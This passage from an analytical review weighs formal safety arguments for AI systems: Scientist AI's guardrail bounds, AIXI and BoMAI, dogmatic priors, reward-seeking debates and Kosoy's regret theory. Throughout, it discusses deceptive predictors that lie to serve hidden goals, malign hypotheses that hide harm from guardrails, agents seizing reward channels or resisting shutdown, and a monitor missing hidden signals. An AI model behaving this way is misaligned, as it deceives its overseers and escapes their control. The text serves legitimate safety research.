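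The appendix supports rarity with a geometrical argument. It treats the predictors in a band as points on a sphere with d dimensions, roughly one for each possible query, and assumes that harm depends on m of those dimensions. In the idealized case where every direction is equally likely, these m dimensions account for m/d of a predictor's squared error on average. With d = 1,000 and m = 10, the average share is 1%, and the probability that it reaches 10% for a given predictor is at most about 4 × 10⁻³². If d and m are both ten times as large, that probability is about 10⁻³¹⁴.

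A neural network's errors are more likely in some directions than others. Bengio and colleagues note that the estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss. Unfamiliar situations are an obvious example, since they seldom appear in training. As a partial remedy, they require training to give a minimum share of its weight to queries about harm. Widespread errors on such queries then raise the loss substantially, but there are so many possible queries that any particular one may still receive almost no weight.

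### Replies on hidden optimizers and intractable posteriors

The most familiar worry about a trained predictor is deceptive alignment, in which it would lie to serve a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the lies makes no difference to the theorem. Enough lies to cause H would make the predictor dangerous whether they came from a hidden optimizer or an ordinary approximation error, and the bound already accounts for that danger. A deceptive network would also have to get the crucial answers wrong while keeping its answers consistent with one another and with the Explainer's stated reasons, since the loss rewards that consistency.

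This reply expresses the whole worry in terms of the two factors but doesn't show that they are small. The strongest reason for expecting a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for bringing anything about. That removes the most direct route to a hidden goal, but training that favours one feature can also favour others that come with it. If planning makes a network better at predicting people who plan, training will favour networks that can plan, and some of those may be more likely to be dangerous. The appendix includes a term for such accidental correlations. Its size is an empirical question, and Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether anything the optimizer responds to, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, can identify the dangerous predictors among those with equal loss.

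They also concede that the Explainer does not reveal everything a network has learned, since knowledge that the network cannot put into words might never appear in the stated reasons. They argue that the safety bound does not require fully solving this problem, because a hidden belief can cause harm only by changing the answers.

Another objection is that nobody can compute an exact posterior over such a large class of models from finite data. Bengio and colleagues reply that a poor approximation calls for wider margins and more frequent refusals, but doesn't give the network a motive to steer the world. This is a good reply to the fear that approximation creates a hidden goal, but it doesn't establish that an approximate guardrail is safe to rely on. An agent trying to get past the guardrail can exploit an error just as easily when no goal caused it. Their claims about accuracy are also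 explicitly asymptotic, and they don't estimate how much data or computation would be enough.

### What the ideal posterior has to recognize

Both routes to safe deployment depend on how well Pₙ predicts harm. The limit result assumes that the ideal guardrail keeps the total risk within A_safe. The main theorem does not formally need this assumption, but Pₙ determines which predictors count as dangerous. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, Pₙ may assign a low probability to harm from releasing it, and a predictor that approves the release would then count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that whether Pₙ is adequate is a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

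The prior affects this too, as the experiments with near-exact inference on altered images showed. Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow mechanisms that also govern some past event, so the laws of nature cannot suddenly change at some future time. But a mechanism can still depend on something that has never happened, such as someone pressing a new button. The prior may therefore contain both the hypothesis that pressing the button causes a disaster and the hypothesis that it is harmless, and their relative weights determine whether the guardrail reacts.

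A posterior could also give weight to models that contain hostile agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, such a model would make the guardrail more cautious because it would predict the harm those agents cause. This holds if the model describes the agents accurately. But in the malign hypotheses from the debate over the conservative imitator, the agents choose the predictions themselves, and they would give a low probability to the harm they want. The ε/δ dispute over how much posterior weight such hypotheses could have is unresolved. Pₙ includes them at whatever weight the prior and the data leave them, and training Q to match Pₙ more closely does not remove them.

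### From a paper to a working guardrail

LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off. That is a fair description of the training target, since a predictor that matched Pₙ would be both more accurate and less deceptive. But safety can still reduce usefulness, because a guardrail protects people by withholding answers and blocking actions. In the bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails left the agent with little reward.

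LawZero plans to use Scientist AI to monitor other companies' most advanced systems and block actions it judges harmful, and to generate hypotheses for scientific research. The July 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. The guarantee covers only the Predictor, so an agent built around it, or several Predictors that affect one another, would need a separate argument.

Some of the proposed tests can be run without the full system. Although the Predictor is meant to be trained from scratch on marked data, Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and compare its reasoning and safety with the original's. They could also train many predictors from different random starts and search those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare after training,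 but it would not by itself show which factor was too large, because the search would examine trained networks, whereas R_shell concerns random ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a search that found none would not certify safety. Even with a perfect test for danger, 1,000 clean results would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% are dangerous.

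## What defenders and critics think the proofs are worth

The main theorem about Scientist AI concerns a trained network, but it leaves open how large its two factors are. The theorems about idealized agents have firmer conclusions, but nobody can build those agents. The value of those conclusions depends partly on what a researcher wants from them. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes two uses of agent theory. Some researchers hope someone will eventually turn their theory into code. Others, including Wyeth, use an ideal agent as a model of very capable systems that people may build by other means.

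### The case for studying an agent nobody can build

A model has to be right only in the respects that matter for the question. AIXI is uncertain about the world but has no limit on computation, and Wyeth thinks this roughly describes an agent much more intelligent than anything it has to deal with. He also sees an advantage in how the mathematics makes such assumptions visible. Cohen and colleagues defend their analysis of BoMAI on similar grounds, arguing that "future AI" is too vague a concept to prove anything about and that all design and analysis is "hand-waving" until someone replaces it with a well-defined algorithm.

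Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard made an older version of this case in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that engineers can test or formally verify only a system that already exists, whereas a mathematical model can reveal the hazards of a whole class of agents in advance. One of their examples is a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their inputs to maximize reward. In 2012 Hibbard described conditions under which an agent avoids this. It needs some prior knowledge of its environment, and it must pursue a utility function defined on its internal model of the world instead of a reward from outside.

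Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this work to astronautics before Sputnik, when scientists worked out from physical law what spaceflight would require. The comparison is imperfect because every rocket obeys the laws of motion, but no known law makes a capable AI system resemble AIXI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that approximating AIXI may not be a fruitful path to human-level AI, but they argue that the hazards affect broad classes of agents, such as those that seek to maximize reward, and that the results also hold for variants of AIXI that need only finite computation. Their reply addresses the objection that AIXI requires infinite computation, but not whether a trained network belongs to one of these classes.

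Wyeth also thinks that engineers can learn from ideal agents which properties to aim for. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* he argues that the theory assumes about the right amount of access to a system's internals. It treats an agent as a planner with a learned predictive model, whose forecasts people can read even if they can't follow how it computes them. A language model trained only to predict text fits this description well. He admits that the fit is lost with later reinforcement learning, which produces behaviour without any explicit plan to inspect. He would like future methods to expose a predictive model again, and to allow features such as a short planning horizon or pessimism about ambiguous situations. He considers these more realistic goals than finding a clean representation of human values inside a network.

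Wyeth himself made the earlier concession that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. He expects the remaining errors to be large enough to spoil any attempt to give a system exactly the right values. The theory therefore leads him to think more about controlling an agent than about aligning its values. One example is an agent that keeps asking for clarification and does little damage in the meantime.

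In July 2026 Wyeth announced AIXI Labs, an organization to pursue this programme. Its core team is Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar, who co-wrote *Golden Handcuffs*. According to *Announcing AIXI Labs*, the team will analyse risks and safeguards for variants of AIXI, then port the most promising safeguards to agents based on language models. The team doesn't intend to make language models more like AIXI. According to the announcement, useful safeguards seem plausible only if alignment turns out to be easy and there is somewhat more time before superintelligence arrives. The announcement contains plans but no results, so it doesn't yet provide evidence that porting works.

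### Whether better learning makes the problem shrink

In the 2021 discussion of the conservative imitator, Michael Cohen gave a general reason to care about perfect Bayesians. If inner misalignment occurred in neural networks but never in perfect Bayesian agents, he argued, it would be a fault of imperfect inference, and more intelligence would tend to remove it. If it also occurred in perfect Bayesians but someone had solved it for them, he thought some of this reassurance would remain, as long as designers were careful to apply the same sort of solution to networks.

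He agreed that networks are the harder case because they have no bound on their errors. A learning method with a proven bound would limit a hidden agent that makes false predictions on purpose, since those predictions are still errors. But the limit might not be strict enough. Suppose a predictor's total error is at most 100 bits, and each deliberate error gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand. Each such error uses about 10 bits, so the bound allows ten of them, and a single one could be catastrophic.

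Evan Hubinger replied that, on this account, a less efficient training process would remove the problem but more intelligent models would not, because exact Bayesian inference is so hard to compute that developers with any realistic amount of computation will get better results from gradient descent. This is a good answer to anyone who expects developers to move towards explicit Bayesian methods as computers improve. It is weaker against the possibility that gradient descent itself approximates Bayesian inference more closely as networks grow. That is an empirical question, and the experiments with digit classifiers support only a rough match on familiar inputs.

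Vanessa Kosoy argued that if a predictor contains a hidden agent that deliberately makes a false prediction, then some part of the computation contains the knowledge that the prediction is false. She concluded that a training method powerful enough to produce this predictor should also be able to produce one that uses the same knowledge to abstain. Hubinger doubted that the two are equally easy to find, because a network that pursues an arbitrary goal by whatever means work can behave well in training without representing the intended objective, while an honest network has to represent it. They did not resolve the disagreement, and neither had a measurement of how hard it is for gradient descent to find each kind of network.

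AIXI Labs makes the stronger claim that agents trained continually by reinforcement learning on long tasks approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The announcement says this claim needs to be made more rigorous. It lists open questions about how an agent inside the world reasons about itself as it improves, and how limits on computation affect the preference for simplicity.

The first commenter on the announcement objects that it conflates defining a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI with showing that the systems people actually train form such a sequence. AIXI solves a problem in which reward is just a quantity to maximize, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. If training makes a system ignore what the reward is meant to signal, developers have a reason to change the training. The commenter thinks this explains why they have settled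 on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. Developers can judge rewards more easily within an episode, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how a system will generalize.

This objection identifies a real gap in the convergence claim, but developers feel pressure to fix a failure only when they notice it. In the loan experiment, for example, the monitor detected almost none of the hidden signals about nationality. To help settle the matter, the commenter suggests building a series of agents, each better at assisting people than the last, until one starts to treat reward as AIXI does.

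Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long disputed the idea that building general intelligence is a matter of finding ever better approximations of AIXI. AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, so it assumes its own computations will continue. It can learn that a cosmic ray might flip a bit in a certain memory chip, and even that the chip's contents match its own calculations. But it expects to keep choosing actions as AIXI would whatever happens to the chip, so it would give up nothing to protect it. More computation doesn't correct this, because the mistake is in the definition of the agent.

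Soares's point counts against proofs of danger as well as proofs of safety, since an agent indifferent to the destruction of its own hardware lacks an ordinary reason to resist people. Trained networks need not share this limitation, because a language model trained on a great deal of text about computers can predict that a damaged computer will stop working. Wyeth accepts that such objections are strong but thinks they matter less for current progress, in which AI systems improve AI by speeding up software engineering instead of by rewriting themselves.

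### Whether the trained system pursues reward

The objection that AIXI's goal is written into its definition applies in some form to most of the theorems. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter, apparently Cohen, replies that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, and doubts that it is likely to be a problem for highly advanced agents.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questions whether reward becomes a trained system's goal. His slogan is "reward is not the optimization target". In deep reinforcement learning, reward determines how the training program changes the weights, and so which computations become stronger. If a robot earns reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, and these may concern rubbish and bins rather than reward. Turner answers the objection that training selects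 for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who pursue many other things.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows the claim, stating only that running a policy trained by current methods "does not necessarily" give a system that acts to maximize the reward function. This is hard to dispute, since the CoinRun agent had earned its reward by reaching coins and still ran past them. The broader prediction that reward will not become a main goal is less certain. Turner himself wrote in 2025 that he had not appreciated how pretraining on text could put thoughts about reward into a system before reinforcement learning begins, and that the question is now empirical.

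Wyeth gives another reason to expect reward-seeking. Developers want to run agents on tasks that last for weeks and to keep training them as they work. Such an agent would receive feedback many times during a task, and developers might also include its rewards in its input. Its situation would then be much like AIXI's, though Wyeth describes three ways it might still pursue something other than reward.

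- After deployment, rewards may stop changing the weights in the way they did during training, so that whatever the system had been optimizing no longer makes sense.
- As it becomes more intelligent, the system may reflect on itself and stop caring about reward, while it continues to act as though it did until it has a chance to do otherwise.
- The system may always have preferred some stand-in for reward, which matched reward closely until circumstances changed.

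Wyeth takes the last two less seriously than he used to. He argues that people worry about neural networks because they generalize well across many tasks, and asks why a system whose goal changed in a certain calendar year would not lose its abilities at the same moment. But a system can keep its abilities while pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent could still get through a level, but it headed for the wrong place. Every obstacle in training had tested that skill, but nothing had tested whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the right-hand wall. Wyeth's argument therefore depends on how well training separates reward from the features that usually occur with it. Varied training helps, as it did in CoinRun, but it can't separate reward from a feature that occurs with it in every training task.

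Turner's objection is stronger against results that assume the agent maximizes reward, such as the proof that AIXI seizes control of its reward and BoMAI's safety argument. It is weaker against the results for the conservative imitator, which has no reward, and the warning about KL penalties, which requires only that training find some behaviour that earns a high score.

### Two ideal agents that behave differently

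Even two versions of AIXI can behave quite differently. The universal prior depends on the length of programs in a particular programming language, represented as a universal Turing machine. The choice of machine makes little difference for prediction, because it changes the bound on total error only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such result holds for AIXI's actions.

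In one construction, AIXI has a lifetime of m steps and every program on the machine begins with m bits that scramble its actions. Averaged over those bits, every action has the same consequences, so every policy is optimal. The other construction, the "dogmatic prior", makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be a world that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π but gives zero reward for ever after its first departure. The dogmatic prior is

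ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. The two parts predict the same observations as long as the agent obeys, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.1, ν holds about 91% of the weight and ξ about 9%. If the agent departs from π, it expects zero from the first part and at most 1 from the second, so departing is worth at most 0.09. AIXI therefore follows π as long as doing so promises more than ε.

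Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, it earns an average of one third per bit. AIXI with the matching prior will do the same, although it would earn more by tossing a coin. Replacing ξ with ξ′ can therefore determine everything the agent does while barely affecting its forecasts. Because ξ′ gives every sequence of observations at least a twentieth of the probability that ξ does, the extra prediction error never totals more than log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

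The dogmatic prior uses the same kind of imaginary world as the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs, but it threatens ruin for every departure from one policy. Whether the result is safe depends on that policy. If the policy is to leave the reward keyboard alone, and it still earns a reasonable reward, this AIXI will never try to seize the keyboard. The familiar warning that AIXI would do so therefore also depends on the choice of machine. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's premise about prior bias allows for this.

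Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural and hope that their results will guide the search for a natural one. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. A designer could require a machine for which a short program translates to and from some standard language, but would then have to choose the standard language instead. This requirement also wouldn't exclude the dogmatic machine for a policy as simple as doing nothing, because short programs can translate between that machine and the standard language in both directions.

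The problem also arises with hypothesis classes other than AIXI's enormous one. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes that do not contain the Bayesian mixture itself, by building a separate punishing version of each environment. Leike and Hutter list exceptions. An agent that plans only one step ahead predicts well whichever universal machine it uses, because the threat of future punishment cannot deter it. This gives some theoretical support for short horizons, although BoMAI's episodes would normally last longer than one step. Extra exploration also overcomes the bias eventually, but the known method requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

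Designs with a mentor depend less on the choice of prior, because the mentor explores on the agent's behalf. Their performance results hold in the limit for any prior that gives the truth some weight, but the constants still change with the universal machine used to define the prior. For example, the conservative imitator keeps the true model in its top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight on the true model. If α is one in a million and w is one in a thousand, the chance of failure is at most 0.1%. If another machine needs ten more bits to describe the same demonstrator, w falls by a factor of about 1,000 and the bound rises to about 100%.

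### A theory of learners that people could run

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents whose proofs cover efficient learners, not only an uncomputable agent. She judges an algorithm by its "regret", the gap between its score and that of an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. The algorithm can work in any way, because Bayesian inference is used only to set the standard of comparison.

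Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, explains the approach in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, which includes Kosoy's replies. Researchers choose a precise condition that would make an AI system safe, then look for algorithms that provably satisfy it. A bound on regret can make traps unlikely. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and falling into a trap early loses 0.5 at every later step. If the average regret per step is at most 0.001, the chance of an early trap is at most 0.2%.

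One of her conditions is the "Hippocratic principle", that an AI should not make things worse than if users acted alone. In her proposed algorithm, the AI and the user share a keyboard, and the user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail. Suppose the user accurately estimates a 1% chance of failing within the next hour. The AI could draw five samples of what the user might do in that hour and carry out the one it expects the user to judge best later. Even if the AI chooses poorly, the risk of failure is at most about 5%, since at least one of the five samples would have to be bad. The AI takes over only if it can show that the expected gain outweighs this extra risk.

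Byrnes finds such arguments suspiciously easy. They rule out a system seizing its off-switch on the grounds that this would lower its score, with no examination of why capable systems might want to. Kosoy compares them to proofs in cryptography, which show that a protocol is secure against every attack within the model's assumptions without having to list the attacks. The comparison is logically fair, but safety proofs for deep learning do not yet have two strengths of cryptographic proofs. A cryptographic program runs the algorithm in the proof, and the proof's unproved assumptions have survived decades of attempts to break them.

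Byrnes's deeper objection is that a system able to invent new concepts must learn which thoughts are worth pursuing. It would set itself subgoals and plan how to reach them, and it might resist being switched off because that would interrupt its work. He therefore expects that nobody can prove a regret bound for such a system without first solving inner misalignment. Kosoy agrees that the theory must cover this kind of learning and says she is trying to formalize it. But she disagrees that her framework leaves out inner misalignment, which it represents as malign hypotheses in the prior.

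In the comments Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes, relative to some natural prior, as it plans further ahead. She thinks deep learning satisfies such a bound too, although nobody can yet describe the prior or the rate. A designer would need the prior to check whether it gives enough weight to hypotheses that predict danger, and the rate to know when the system becomes safe. She grants that researchers can prove little about deep versions of these algorithms "because we understand deep learning so poorly".

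A commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation*, apparently Kosoy, grades theories by their distance from the running system.

| Level | Subject of the theorem | Relation to the system in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact algorithm | Engineers can verify the code itself |
| 2 | A feasible but impractical algorithm | The code is very similar in concept, with good arguments that the differences do no harm |
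| 3 | An idealized algorithm | The code takes its inspiration from the theory but relies heavily on heuristics |
| 4 | An agent such as AIXI | The code bears little direct resemblance to the theory |

Wyeth thinks doing better than level 3 or 4 is unrealistic, and the commenter hopes to prove him wrong. BoMAI, the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs are at level 4. The verified controllers of Lechner and colleagues are at level 1 but need an exact description of their surroundings. The commenter also suggests that an unexplained heuristic could be used at the first two levels by building it into a system that provably does no worse than a simple reference policy, such as doing nothing, whatever the heuristic outputs. Proving this would not require explaining how the network inside works.

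### Whether proofs of danger carry over more easily

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict that an alignment plan will fail. He is much more careful about concluding that a plan will work, because a very capable system may find any place where the model departs from reality. Simple arithmetic supports this asymmetry. Suppose a network's chance of disaster over a whole run differs from the ideal agent's by at most 0.63, which is the figure that an error of 0.001 per step produces over 1,000 steps. If the ideal agent is certain to cause a disaster, the network's chance of causing one is still at least 0.37, which is high enough to reject the plan. If the ideal agent is certain to be safe, the network's chance could be as high as 0.63, and even a tighter bound of 0.1 would allow a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

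| Result for the ideal agent | Its chance of disaster | Network within 0.1 | Network within 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | 0.9 | At least 0.8 | At least 0.27 |
| Proof of safety | One in a billion | At most about 0.1 | At most about 0.63 |

A proof that an ideal agent is dangerous can still give serious reason for concern about a network that approximates the agent too crudely for a safety guarantee to carry over. Proofs of danger lose this advantage over safety guarantees if the network isn't close to the ideal agent at all. No known network comes within 0.001 of AIXI's choices on every history. A proof of danger then needs a separate argument that the network shares the feature that causes the harm. When that feature is the pursuit of reward, critics dispute that networks share it.

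Proofs of danger also tend to assume a competent agent, whereas safety sometimes requires much less. MONA worked without BoMAI's exact inference, although only a design principle carried over, not a guarantee. The warning about KL penalties partly held in a language model, and that part required only a base model that readily continues a simple pattern. How much a proof requires of the agent better predicts whether it will carry over to neural networks than whether its conclusion is reassuring.

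If stronger systems approach the ideal, theorems about safe ideal agents and theorems about dangerous ones both become more relevant, so convergence alone does not favour either side. But safety is harder to establish than danger, because a system must be safe at every stage of its development to avoid a disaster. Several of the safety theorems hold only in the limit, so they do not cover the earlier stages.

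A proof that a single ideal agent is dangerous or safe can also refute a general claim. The proof that a KL penalty fails with a Bayesian imitator refutes the claim that such a penalty restrains every capable agent. The proof about BoMAI, if its assumptions hold, refutes the claim that every capable reward maximizer has a reason to seek power in the outside world. Neither proof predicts what a particular network will do. But a developer whose safety argument relies on the first claim, or a critic whose argument relies on the second, has to add a premise about how trained networks differ from the ideal agent and find evidence for it.
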